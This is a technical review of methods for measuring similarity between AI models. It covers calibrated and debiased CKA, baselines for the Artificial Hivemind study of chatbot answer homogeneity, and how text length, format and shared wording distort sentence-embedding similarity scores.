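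Murphy and colleagues compared a random matrix of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 features with random matrices that had between 10 and 250,000 features. Ordinary CKA rose with the number of features, while debiased CKA stayed near zero. They then compared an image-recognition network with brain scans of people who had looked at the same 720 pictures. Ordinary CKA was only slightly higher when the scans were in the correct order than when they were shuffled. Debiased CKA was positive only for the correct order, and only in some brain regions. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports a similar problem in language models, where adding noise or shuffling the correspondence raised ordinary CKA but not debiased CKA.

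In the synthetic tests of Gröger and colleagues, calibrated CKA closely matched debiased CKA, both with and without a real signal. Debiasing is therefore a good and simpler option for one pair of layers chosen in advance. But it does not correct for picking the best of many layer pairs, and it has no counterpart for mKNN. One can combine debiasing with calibration by running the shuffling procedure on debiased scores.

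Debiased CKA can also be too low. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can be arbitrarily small for perfectly aligned representations when researchers record only a sample of both the neurons and the inputs. This matters most for brains, where recording every neuron is impossible, and less for open models, where researchers can usually read the whole layer.

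### What a calibrated score leaves open

Calibrating the maximum score across layer pairs can understate the similarity of the best-matching pair, because another pair can raise the chance threshold. Suppose the best-matching pair has a score of 0.30 and a chance threshold of 0.10, but another pair, with no real similarity, has such a high effective dimension that it reaches 0.22 by chance. The threshold for the maximum is then at least 0.22, so the calibrated score is at most 0.10. If the researcher had chosen the best-matching pair in advance and calibrated it alone, its calibrated score would be 0.22.

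Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that this can distort comparisons between models of different sizes. Calibration had largely removed the reported rise in CKA with model size, but they found that it can also reverse such a trend, because the chance level of the maximum grows with effective dimension. The false-positive guarantee still holds, so their objection concerns the size of the calibrated score, not whether the similarity exceeds chance. A sensible precaution is to choose the layers in advance, such as the middle or last layer of each model, and report their calibrated score alongside the maximum.

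A more basic limit is that shuffling only tests whether two models' representations are completely unrelated. Two models fine-tuned from one checkpoint would easily beat this baseline, even if they had become less similar ever since. All 204 pairs of vision and language models in the study by Gröger and colleagues beat chance on both CKA and mKNN. A positive calibrated score measures how similar two models are, and all of that similarity may have been there from the start.

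Even untrained models can pass this test, because wide random layers preserve the dot products among their inputs, as the previous section showed, and shuffling destroys the resulting agreement. For two random linear layers of width d, given the same Gaussian inputs with p independent dimensions, the true CKA is about d/(d + p), which approaches 1 as the layers widen. Gröger and colleagues found that calibrated CKA stayed at zero when they fed the same Gaussian inputs to unrelated random networks, but that result can't hold for all random networks. Calibrated scores for trained models therefore still need to be compared with scores for untrained copies, calibrated in the same way.

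The calibrated score can also change because the threshold changes. Suppose the raw score is 0.30 at two checkpoints, but the threshold falls from 0.22 to 0.15 because the layers' effective dimension has dropped. The calibrated score then rises from 0.10 to 0.18. This rise might reflect a stronger relation that the falling chance level had hidden, but readers also need the raw scores and thresholds to judge that.

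Finally, the guarantee assumes that any reordering of the inputs would be equally likely if the models were unrelated. Grouped inputs violate this assumption. If the inputs are ten frames from each of 100 videos, for example, a full shuffle scatters the frames, so the models can beat chance merely because each gives similar vectors to frames from the same video. Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles in such cases. Shuffling whole videos while keeping their frames together tests whether the models agree on how the videos relate to one another. Shuffling frames only within each video tests whether the models agree on the finer differences among its frames.

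## Baselines for comparing generated text

The text equivalent of the shuffling test uses as its baseline the similarity between one model's answer to a prompt and another model's answer to a different prompt. This baseline is very easy to exceed. Two chatbots asked for a birthday message will both write something short and cheerful about a birthday, and that alone makes their answers more alike than a birthday message and an essay on global warming. It is harder to find out how similar two answers to the same prompt would be if they didn't share an idea.

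### The usual procedure

Jiang and colleagues carried out the best-known comparison of this kind, the Artificial Hivemind study, as follows:

1. Choose prompts that allow many good answers. They took 100 from Infinity-Chat, their collection of about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to GPT-4. One was "Write a metaphor involving time."
2. Sample many answers from each model. They took 50 per prompt, at settings that leave the choice of words fairly random.
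3. Turn every answer into a vector with a single sentence encoder. They used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small.
4. For each pair of models, average the cosine similarity between their answers to the same prompt, and then average over the prompts.
5. Compare the result with a threshold, such as 0.8, and with a baseline.

As a formula, the similarity of models A and B is

S(A, B) = average of cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)

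where aᵢ and bⱼ are answers by A and B to the same prompt. With 50 answers from each model, every prompt offers 2,500 such pairs.

Jiang and colleagues tested more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25. The average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and a version of GPT-4o, from developers in different countries, reached 0.81. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to the same prompt was above 0.8. By comparison, randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

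Some prompts were less open than others. Jiang and colleagues had three judges rate each of 100 prompts. A majority of the judges considered 89% of these prompts open-ended, but in about 19% of the ratings, the judge estimated that there were fewer than three reasonable answers. Similarity was only slightly lower on the more open prompts (0.800 versus 0.837).

These numbers all describe one moment, so they can show similarity but not convergence. The models came out at different times, but the analysis pools them without testing whether newer ones are more similar to each other than older ones are. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* makes the same criticism of earlier homogeneity research in general, describing it as a series of snapshots.

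### Answers that share a prompt but not an idea

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined the study using answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared from 43 of the original models. They first compared answers to unrelated prompts, such as a blurb for an invented religion and an explanation of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen, and found a median cosine similarity of about 0.11. A score of 0.8 is extraordinary by this baseline, since only about one unrelated pair in 2,000 reaches it. But any answers to the same question will score above the baseline, whether models or people wrote them.

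Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a stricter comparison, the same-prompt baseline, which uses answers that express different ideas in response to the same prompt. For example, one metaphor might compare time to a river and another to a thief who steals hours. The two answers share a topic and a language and are about the same length, so their similarity shows how much the prompt contributes.

To find such pairs, Schaeffer and colleagues used two methods to identify answers that express different ideas. For 50 prompts, they used clustering algorithms to group answers with nearby embeddings, and kept only pairs from different groups. For 15 prompts, they gave the language model Claude Fable 5 only the text of 100 answers per prompt, not the embeddings, and had it assign each answer to one core idea.

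| Pairs of answers | Median cosine similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different clusters | 0.723 | 32% |
| Same prompt, different labelled ideas | 0.703 | 20% |

Clustering is partly circular, because it uses the embeddings both to separate the answers and to measure how similar they are. Labelling avoids that problem but depends on how finely the model divides ideas. If the model labels "time is a river" and "time is a stream" as different ideas, it adds very similar pairs to the baseline and raises it. Still, the two methods gave nearly the same median, and changing the number of clusters in the fallback algorithm from three to eight moved the median only from 0.715 to 0.728.

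The median hides large differences between prompts. With clustering, the baseline for individual prompts ranged from 0.26 to 0.90, and for 11 of the 50 prompts it was above 0.8. A similarity of 0.75 would be well above the baseline for some prompts but below it for others, so a single threshold makes little sense. It is better to compare the similarity for each prompt with that prompt's own baseline, then average the differences.

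Schaeffer and colleagues measured the baseline on text by models, so any phrasing habits that all chatbots share raise the baseline too. Subtracting it therefore removes shared style, which makes it unsuitable for testing whether chatbots share a style. Style seems to matter little on its own, because answers to different prompts scored 0.111 when they came from one model and 0.109 when they came from two. But it may matter more when the topic is also the same.

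### How much similarity remains

Jiang and colleagues reported that 61.2% of response pairs exceeded 0.8. That is 1.9 times the share in the table for clusters and 3.1 times the share for labelled ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the similarity is real but smaller than the original baseline made it appear.

However, the 61.2% comes from comparing repeated answers by the same model, not answers by different models. Jiang and colleagues also generated those answers with min-p, a sampling method they tried in the hope of getting more variety. They describe the figure as a share of response pairs, but the accompanying plot seems to show average similarities per prompt, which vary less than individual pairs do. The ratios of 1.9 and 3.1 are therefore a poor guide to how closely different models resemble one another.

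For that question, the same-prompt baseline is a more useful comparison. The cross-model averages run from 0.71 to 0.82, and the baseline is 0.70 to 0.72. The least similar models are therefore about as similar as answers with different ideas, and the most similar are about 0.1 above that level. Against a baseline of unrelated prompts, the same models would seem to be 0.6 to 0.7 above it. The comparison is rough because it sets averages against medians and the sets of prompts differ, but these differences can't explain such a large gap between the two baselines.

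Even a clear excess over the same-prompt baseline would not show that models are unusually alike. The baseline includes only pairs with different ideas, but people who have never met sometimes have the same idea. If 60% of people compared time to a river, 36% of randomly chosen pairs would share that metaphor, and the average similarity of all random pairs would exceed the baseline too. The baseline measures how much of a score the prompt explains, but not how often independent writers would agree.

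Cosine similarity is also an unreliable sign that two answers share an idea. Using the labelled answers, Schaeffer and colleagues compared pairs that shared an idea with pairs that didn't. The pair with the shared idea had the higher cosine similarity only about 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This is partly because encoders also respond to wording.

Wigler and Tsfasman (2026), in *Reach Into The CHOIR*, avoided thresholds on cosine similarity between whole answers. They gave the same 100 prompts to nine models, asked for ranked lists of answers, and grouped the items into concepts. They then compared the models' lists with a score that gives the top items more weight. For a chance baseline, they randomly reassigned concepts among the models 1,000 times. Agreement was above chance on 93 of the 100 prompts. Across the 24 narrowest prompts it averaged 6.5 times the chance level,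 but across the 13 broadest only 1.09 times. (Part of this contrast is built in, because their measure of breadth itself falls as the models' agreement rises.)

When Wigler and Tsfasman had each model answer in five different personas, a simple classifier identified the model from its concepts 87.7% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. So two models can agree more than chance predicts even when their answers differ enough to identify each model.

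### The dispute over time metaphors

In the original study, Jiang and colleagues collected 1,250 answers from 25 models to the prompt about time, reduced the embeddings to two dimensions and plotted them. They saw two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new answers from 15 mostly newer models and also analysed 2,150 of the original answers. A two-dimensional plot captured only about a third of the variation in the new answers and 18 to 19% in the original ones, so answers that look close together on the plot may be far apart in the full space. Clustering algorithms that used more dimensions usually found more than two groups, but the number depends heavily on the settings, and some coarse settings produced exactly two.

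Labeling the answers by metaphor gives a clearer result. In the new collection, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river, 18.4% to a sculptor, 16.4% to a pickpocket and 13.6% to a weaver. These shares add up to more than 100% because some answers offered several metaphors. Many other comparisons, including candles and glaciers, were rarer. In the original paper's answers, the river's share was even higher, at 90.2%, followed by thieves at 4.5%, while weaving had 3.3%.

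The labels therefore contradict the description of two main clusters, but they don't show that the answers were diverse. Much of the long tail came from a few models that responded with a menu of metaphors instead of choosing one. Schaeffer and colleagues measured this with the effective number of metaphors:

N = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ)

Here pₖ is the share of metaphor k. Two equally common metaphors give N = 2, and a single metaphor gives N = 1. N was 6.23 over all the new answers. It fell to 1.86 among the 617 answers that committed to one metaphor, and the river's share rose to 85.1%. One dominant metaphor should worry anyone concerned about homogeneity at least as much as two would.

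The diversity of answers also depends on the topic. Schaeffer and colleagues tried 12 topics and found that answers about time were among the least diverse. The most common idea accounted for about 68% of labelled answers about time, but only 23% of those about nature. Establishing how similar models are in general therefore takes more than one prompt, though a single prompt can serve as an illustration.

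Jiang and colleagues call the split between river and weaver a clear pattern. But they acknowledge that their analysis may oversimplify creative expression and that embedding similarity may not capture all the variation in the answers.

### Repeated samples of one model

An average similarity of 0.75 between two models' answers might mean that the models are nearly interchangeable or quite different, depending on how similar each model's answers are to its own other answers. In the Artificial Hivemind study, repeated answers by a November 2024 version of GPT-4o had an average similarity of 0.882, while those by Llama 3.2-1B, a much smaller model, averaged only 0.746. No other model could be expected to score 0.88 with Llama 3.2-1B, since Llama's own answers are less similar to each other than that.

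One can correct for this by combining the three averages:

D(A, B) = S(A, A) + S(B, B) − 2S(A, B)

S(A, A) is the average similarity between different answers by model A to the same prompt. If the encoder's vectors have length 1, D estimates the squared distance between the two models' average answer vectors for a prompt, averaged over prompts. D should be close to 0 for two copies of the same model, even if their answers vary widely.

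The full results that Jiang and colleagues published make this calculation possible. Here are four models compared with the November 2024 version of GPT-4o:

| Other model | Its similarity to itself | Its similarity to GPT-4o | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 0.861 | 0.822 | 0.099 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.863 | 0.814 | 0.117 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.746 | 0.701 | 0.226 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.887 | 0.751 | 0.267 |

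GPT-4o is closer to Claude 3.5 Sonnet than to Llama 3.2-1B in raw similarity, but closer to Llama after the correction. Claude's answers are consistent but differ from GPT-4o's, while Llama's are scattered around an average somewhat closer to GPT-4o's. DeepSeek-V3 is almost as close to this version of GPT-4o as the GPT-4o version released three months earlier is.

The correction also prevents mistaking increased repetition for convergence. Suppose two models both compare time to a river in 60% of their answers and to a thief in 40%. Answers with the same metaphor have a similarity of 0.85, and answers with different metaphors have 0.70. The average similarity between the models is then about 0.78. If their next versions both choose the river 90% of the time, the average rises to about 0.82 because each model has become more repetitive. The two models had identical habits both before and after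 the change, so D is 0 both times.

D compares only average answers, so it can miss the difference between a model that always gives a middling answer and one that alternates between two extremes. Repeated samples also depend on the sampling settings. A lower temperature usually makes each model more consistent, so researchers should use the same settings for every model if they can.

Jiang and colleagues used repeated samples in another way. They pooled all 1,250 answers to a prompt and counted how many of the 25 models contributed to the 50 most similar ones. The average was about eight. If every model had its own distinct answers, the count would be one. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that 50 answers drawn at random from the pool would include about 22 models. That is only a rough upper reference, because the most similar answers are not a random draw, but it suggests that the models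 overlap without being interchangeable.

Identical answers also need a baseline. Jiang and colleagues found that two models gave exactly the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Both models belong to the Qwen family, so a common origin may explain the match. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that people also give identical answers when a prompt allows little variation, such as one that asks them to complete the phrase "as busy as a".

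### Human answers

Much of this research stems from a fear that people who rely on chatbots will all end up with the same ideas. Assessing that risk requires knowing how similar people's own answers are. The study did not measure how much people's metaphors about time vary. In announcing the study's best paper award, the Allen School (2026), the University of Washington's computer science school, supposed that ten people might give ten unique metaphors. That guess may be too generous, because people have compared time to a river since antiquity. When 90% of models' answers make the same comparison, the models may have collapsed onto one idea, or they may reflect what people usually write.

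Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, did collect human answers, though to different prompts. They gave three standard creativity tests to 102 people and 22 language models. One test asks for unusual uses of an object such as a fork, another for a chain of associated words, and the third for ten unrelated words. These formats leave little room for differences in sentence structure, which could distort the comparison. For the statistical tests, they kept only one model from each of seven families, so that related models wouldn't inflate the measured similarity. The models' answers were still much more alike than the people's. Telling the models to be more creative made their answers slightly more varied, but not as varied as the people's.

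This is the best evidence here that models are more alike than people are, but the 102 participants had different backgrounds, while every model in the main comparison received the same instruction to be a helpful assistant. Giving each model a different character might narrow the gap. Results for lists of words also may not carry over to stories or advice.

Human answers are also increasingly hard to collect, because paid participants may use chatbots, which would make the human group look more uniform than it is. Wenger and Kenett removed 12 suspicious participants and also used answers that people had given in person before chatbots were common. But these earlier answers are public, so models may have been trained on them. Schaeffer and colleagues collected human answers to three prompts but did not use them, because they suspected that most came from language models.

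### Which baseline to use

Each baseline answers a different question:

| Baseline | Question it answers | Value on Infinity-Chat prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated prompts | Do the two answers address the same request? | About 0.11 |
| Same prompt, different ideas | Do they share more than the request, format and style? | 0.70 to 0.72 |
| Repeated samples of one model | How close are two models to being interchangeable? | Differs by model, for example 0.75 or 0.88 |
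| Human answers | Are models more alike than people? | Unknown |

Someone who wants a second opinion from another chatbot should compare its answers with repeated samples from the first. If the second model adds no more variety than asking the first one again, there is little reason to pay for both. Studies of the effect on culture need human answers as the baseline. Unrelated prompts are mainly useful for checking that the encoder and the code work, because a score near 0.11 for two answers to the same question would suggest a mistake.

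Every model should get the same prompt, whatever the baseline. Light paraphrasing makes only a small difference. In a test by Jiang and colleagues, a model's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.821, compared with 0.781 between its answers to that prompt and its answers to paraphrases of it. Asking for originality has a larger effect. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to act as a poet known for startling images, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%.

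A study of convergence needs a new baseline for each date. If newer models write longer answers or adopt a common format, even answers with different ideas may get higher similarity scores. Suppose the similarity between two models' answers rises from 0.76 to 0.80 over a year, while the same-prompt baseline rises from 0.70 to 0.74. The similarity is 0.06 above the baseline both times, so the rise is not evidence that the models' ideas have become more alike.

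## How shared wording can hide or imitate agreement in meaning

A sentence encoder responds both to semantic agreement, where two texts say the same thing even if their wording differs, and to surface overlap, where they share words, sentence structure, format or length regardless of meaning. Longer answers, for example, can raise a similarity score even when the ideas in them stay the same. Models that have picked up the same stock phrases may therefore seem to agree more than they do, while models that express one idea in different words may seem to disagree. Recomputing the same-prompt baseline at each date corrects for surface habits that all the models share, but a baseline pooled over many models doesn't correct for habits that only two of them share.

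### How surface overlap gets into an embedding

A sentence encoder splits a text into tokens and computes a vector for each one, which also depends on the tokens around it. It then combines these into a single vector for the whole text, a step called pooling. A common method, mean pooling, takes the average:

h = (1/n) Σ hᵢ

Here hᵢ is the vector of token i, and n is the number of tokens. Other encoders use only the vector of the last token, which carries information about the earlier ones.

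Shared words have the most direct effect. If two ten-word sentences differ in one word, the encoder starts from nine identical words, so the two averages are usually close. The tenth word may reverse the meaning, but its vector makes up only about a tenth of the average. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example using the SONAR encoder and a long sentence about research grants. Two versions that differed only in the harmless words "very well" had a cosine similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them raised the similarity to 0.98.

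Sentence structure has a weaker effect under mean pooling, because an average doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Structure affects the average only through the context that each token's vector carries. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) compared averaging the token vectors inside a language model with joining them end to end. Averaging lowered the similarity of sentences that shared only their structure and raised the similarity of paraphrases.

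Format can affect similarity scores because headings, bullet points and bold markers are tokens too. Chatbots often add them unprompted, which *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) traces to training data full of markdown, a simple notation for formatting. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) found clear differences in how often models use bold text, headers and lists, so format can make one pair of models look closer and another look further apart. The size of the effect depends on the encoder. According to *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025), even extra spaces affect some encoders and not others. In *Practical RAG Evaluation* (2025), conversational noise in search queries lowered cosine similarity by 20 to 40%, while changes to capitalization, punctuation and accents had only small effects.

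Encoders also have a maximum input length, as *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) points out, and cut off whatever exceeds it. If two long answers have similar introductions and then disagree, the encoder may never process the disagreement.

Length has a subtler effect. In many language models, all token vectors lean in a common direction. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, treat each token's vector as this common direction, μ, plus random noise. Averaging over n tokens leaves μ intact but shrinks the noise in proportion to 1/√n. Long texts therefore end up closer to μ, and so closer to each other. For two unrelated texts of m and n tokens, the expected cosine similarity is about

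1 / √[(1 + ρ/m)(1 + ρ/n)]

where ρ is the energy of the noise in one token's vector divided by that of the common direction. Mitra and Kumar ran a simulation with ρ at about 41. At that value, two unrelated texts of 30 tokens have an expected similarity of 0.42, and two of 100 tokens have 0.71.

The last influence is the encoder's training. Many encoders learn from pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer. Training moves the vectors of each pair closer together and away from those of other texts. Most of those other texts differ in topic and wording, so an encoder can do well in training without becoming very sensitive to a word like "not". The similarity it assigns to two texts also depends on which pairs its developers chose.

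### A false trend caused by length

Training an encoder for sentence similarity does not reliably reduce the effect of text length on similarity scores. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut 20,000 Reddit comments to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words. With DeBERTa, a language model not trained for sentence similarity, the average similarity between comments rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150. With BGE, which was trained for it, the average rose even more, from 0.452 to 0.612. With mpnet, another encoder trained for it, the average stayed between 0.125 and 0.151.

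Some researchers have found no such problem. *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) checked each component of one encoder's vectors over 4,410 examples and found no correlation with length strong enough to change cosine similarity much. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) compared texts that repeat one sentence with texts that add new ones, and concluded that embeddings crowd together because pooling averages over changes of meaning within a text, not because of length itself. The distinction matters for designing encoders. But longer chatbot answers usually cover more ground as well, so for someone comparing chatbots, the two explanations are hard to tell apart and call for the same precautions.

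Length becomes a serious problem when it changes over time. Liu and Shu collected 575,000 answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Measured with DeBERTa, answers on two of its technical sites abruptly became more alike after the release of ChatGPT, by about 1.6 standard deviations of the monthly score. Answers on those sites had also grown longer, from an average of 95 words to 110 on one of them, so the increase in similarity may reflect length rather than people converging on a chatbot's style.

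To test how much of the rise could be due to length, Liu and Shu replaced every answer with a random one of almost the same length and measured again. This placebo keeps the distribution of lengths and removes everything else about a given month. The measured value still rose by 1.9 standard deviations on one site and 2.1 on the other, so length can account for the whole increase.

Liu and Shu also reviewed 31 studies that used embeddings to measure homogeneity. Twelve compared time periods, and Liu and Shu could not verify that any of these had adjusted the similarity itself for text length. One of the studies they rate as exposed to this problem concerns successive model releases.

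### Four kinds of sentence pair

Words cause a different problem from length, because they also carry the meaning. Take the sentence "The bank should approve the loan" and compare it with four others:

| | Similar wording | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | The bank should grant the loan. | Lend them the money they asked for. |
| Opposite meaning | The bank should reject the loan. | Don't lend them the money they asked for. |

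The Jaccard index measures word overlap by dividing the number of distinct words two texts share by the number that appear in either. It is 0.67 for both sentences on the left, and 0.09 and 0.08 for those on the right. An encoder that mainly tracked words would give both sentences on the left a high score and both on the right a low one. The high score for "reject" would then look like agreement in meaning where there is none, and the low score for "Lend them the money" would hide agreement that exists.

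These two errors matter most because the pairs that cause them are common. People usually reverse a statement by changing a word or two, but they often change nearly every word when they restate it. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, found this pattern in short instructions. Reversed versions had an average Jaccard index of about 0.72 with the original, while faithful full rewrites had about 0.06. A collection of naturally written examples may therefore contain few pairs from the other two cells of the grid, and without them we cannot separate the effect of wording from that of meaning.

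### Tests with triplets

A direct way to test an encoder is to set wording against meaning. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) uses triplets of an original sentence a, a paraphrase p in different words, and a distractor d that keeps most of the original's words but changes its meaning. In one triplet, the original describes a motorcycle parked inside a building, the paraphrase is "The building contains the parked motorcycle", and the distractor changes "inside" to "outside".

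An encoder passes a triplet if the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor:

distance(a, p) < min{distance(a, d), distance(p, d)}

The original and the paraphrase thus have to be the closest of the three possible pairs, which would happen a third of the time if the distances were random.

Rizwan and colleagues ran the test on every layer of six models. Four were the ordinary and instruction-tuned versions of the language models Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. The other two, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B, were embedding models, trained to place texts by meaning. The triplets came from two collections. In CounterFact, the distractor names a different person or place, as when "Justin Fleming" becomes "Andrew Durante". In SugarCrepe++, the distractor makes finer changes to the objects, attributes and relations in picture captions.

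The embedding models were nearly perfect on CounterFact. On SugarCrepe++, they did best when the distractor changed the main object, and did poorly when it changed only an attribute (open versus closed) or a relation (inside versus outside). Rizwan and colleagues suggest that training for similarity favours the differences that are easiest to detect, such as names. The ordinary and instruction-tuned models also made errors throughout their layers, though fewer in the later ones. Averaging the token vectors usually worked better than using only the last one.

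This pattern matters when comparing chatbots because two models' answers can share a template but differ on whether to "raise the dose" or "lower the dose". An encoder that passes a test with changed names may still miss that difference.

Opinions are even harder to compare. In *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) took statements people had written on political and social questions and had GPT-4o write two versions of each, one with the same stance in new words and one with the opposite stance in nearly the same words. An encoder passed if it placed the original closer to the version with the same stance, so guessing would score 50%. Across 875 triplets, the four encoders scored 48.3%, 26.7%, 8.2% and 6.3%. The last three scored well below chance because the version with the closer wording was consistently the wrong answer.

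Results also vary widely between encoders on simpler changes. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) compared negated sentences with sentences that had small, harmless changes. The best encoders gave the two groups almost entirely separate scores. With others, the scores overlapped almost completely, and one encoder rated the negated sentences as more similar to the originals than the harmless variants were. The test also became less sensitive as sentences grew longer, which is a concern for anyone using it to choose an encoder for chatbot answers of several paragraphs.

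### Thresholds that approved reversed instructions

Some software uses embeddings to check whether a rewritten text has kept its meaning. Frias audited one such check, a "drift guard" that compares a rewritten instruction for an AI agent with the original and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. He tested it on 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, such as by negating an instruction, deleting a condition, altering a quantity or weakening "must" to "should". The guard flagged none of them. One rewrite changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" for patients with chest tightness, and its similarity to the original was 0.9608.

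A higher threshold would not have fixed this. The harmful rewrites scored between 0.832 and 0.9997, and 15 faithful ones scored between 0.869 and 0.993, so any threshold that catches most of the harmful rewrites also rejects many of the faithful ones. Frias measured this with balanced accuracy, the average of the share of harmful rewrites caught and the share of faithful ones approved. Even a threshold chosen with knowledge of the answers scored at most 0.58, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

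The audit also tested nine encoder configurations on 80 sentence pairs, divided equally among the cells of a grid like the one above. Frias tried five commonly used thresholds between 0.30 and 0.95. The median balanced accuracy was 0.525, and the best was 0.700. The ideal threshold typically differed by about 0.26 between pairs with similar wording and pairs with different wording. A fixed threshold such as 0.8, which the Artificial Hivemind study used for chatbot answers, is therefore likely to be too lenient for answers that share a template and too strict for answers that don't.

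Frias's results come from small collections of short instructions, with one annotator and one deployed system, so they can't establish how often such checks fail in general. They do show that a high threshold doesn't guarantee agreement, since the drug example would have passed at 0.95.

### Evidence that encoders do represent meaning

Despite these failures, embeddings contain more than wording. Frias nearly concluded otherwise from his first comparison, in which reversing an instruction moved its embedding less than restating it did in all 180 cases. But the reversals had kept most of the original words, while the restatements had not. When he compared the two with equal word overlap, the reversal moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons.

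Frias then asked how often a faithful paraphrase would score higher than a reversal when both shared about 72% of their words with the original. For the two strongest encoders, it was 79% to 90% of the time, depending on the encoder and the task. One of these was a BGE encoder. In the test by Blair and colleagues, an encoder from the same family picked the matching opinion only 6.3% of the time. The two tests used different texts, and Blair and colleagues also gave the opposite opinion a large advantage in wording, which Frias removed. A plausible reading is that such encoders represent meaning, but that a large difference in wording can outweigh it.

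Further training can change how much embeddings reflect wording rather than meaning. In *Do General NLP Embeddings Capture Ontological Reasoning?* (2026), models had to pick the right statement over a contradictory one with nearly the same words. The best of more than 25 existing models succeeded 57% of the time. Training on triplets raised one model's score on this test from about 43% to 97 or 98%, depending on the method. That is strong evidence that the problem lies in the usual training and not in embeddings as such, though a specially trained encoder may not do as well on other kinds of text.

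Encoders can also recognise paraphrases that share few words. Umair and de Ruiter (2026), in *Using Semantic Uncertainty to Estimate Transition Relevance in Turn-taking*, tested an encoder on short continuations of spoken sentences. One triplet contained "was a really tough experience", its paraphrase "was incredibly challenging and difficult", and the unrelated "from the main hallway suddenly". In 77 of 78 triplets, the encoder placed the original closer to its paraphrase than to the unrelated continuation. The average similarity was 0.861 for paraphrases and 0.654 for unrelated continuations.

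This is reassuring about hidden agreement but less so about imitated agreement, because the unrelated continuation shared neither meaning nor wording with the original. A distractor with similar wording but a different meaning, such as "was a really great experience", would have been a harder test.

A high similarity score between texts that share few words can also mislead. *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026) reports that answers by four language models had more than 99% cosine similarity to reference summaries despite sharing very few words with them, and interprets this as a sign that the models had captured the meaning in different words. However, a separate test found logical entailment, meaning that one text follows from the other, in only 3.4 to 9.0% of cases. Another possible explanation for the high similarity is that the encoder gives almost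 any two texts a high score. In Liu and Shu's data, random pairs of Reddit comments averaged 0.924 with DeBERTa.

### Separating syntax from meaning

If wording and meaning occupied separate directions in a model's internal vectors, one could subtract the wording. Acevedo and colleagues tested a version of this idea for syntax in DeepSeek-V3, a very large language model. They collected about 2,000 pairs of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but different meanings, such as "We can barely see the stars" and "You could neatly arrange the items".

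To estimate the syntactic component of a sentence, they averaged the vectors of other sentences with the same sequence. The differences in meaning should mostly cancel out, leaving what the sentences have in common. For the semantic component, they averaged the vectors of the sentence's translations into six languages, which share its meaning but not its words. They then removed each component, C, from the sentence's vector, X, by subtracting the part of X that points in the same direction:

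X − (X · C / ‖C‖²) C

Two tests showed what the removal had destroyed. In one, a simple classifier had to identify the sequence of parts of speech. In the other, the researchers checked how often a sentence's paraphrase was among the three closest candidates. These are the best results from any layer:

| Component removed | Syntax identified | Paraphrase found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 85% |
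| Syntactic | 10% | 90% |
| Semantic | 85% | 66% |

Removing the syntactic component made syntax almost impossible to identify but slightly improved the search for paraphrases. Removing the semantic component had the opposite effect, so the two kinds of information are at least partly separate in this model.

The separation is incomplete, however. Acevedo and colleagues measured whether a set of sentences and the set of their paraphrases had the same nearest neighbours. Removing syntax made the paraphrases less similar by this measure, especially in the middle layers. They suggest that syntax carries part of the meaning, such as which noun goes with which verb. The components also accounted for at most about 40% of a vector's squared length in those layers, and the sentences had no more than ten words. The method is therefore not ready to remove syntax from the embeddings of long chatbot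 answers, but the results suggest that researchers could reduce its influence without losing most of the meaning.

### Controls, in order

No correction works for every encoder, so each encoder should first be tested on the kind of text it will compare. The test needs real answers from the models and two versions of each, a paraphrase in new words and a near-copy with a different idea. For example, the near-copy of "time is a thief who steals our hours" could be "time is a friend who saves our hours." The encoder should then be judged by the pass rule of Rizwan and colleagues. The test answers should be as long as the real ones, and somebody outside the project should write some of them. Frias tried to repair the drift guard by accounting for word overlap. Its balanced accuracy was 0.750 on his project's own collection of rewrites but fell to 0.533 on a collection written separately.

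The next step is to equalise length and format. The easiest way is to ask every model for plain text of the same length when collecting the answers. With existing answers, researchers can strip out the markup and compare only answers of similar length. Cutting every answer to a fixed number of words also works, but it discards whatever comes later. Liu and Shu's placebo is a useful addition because it only reshuffles embeddings the researcher has already computed.

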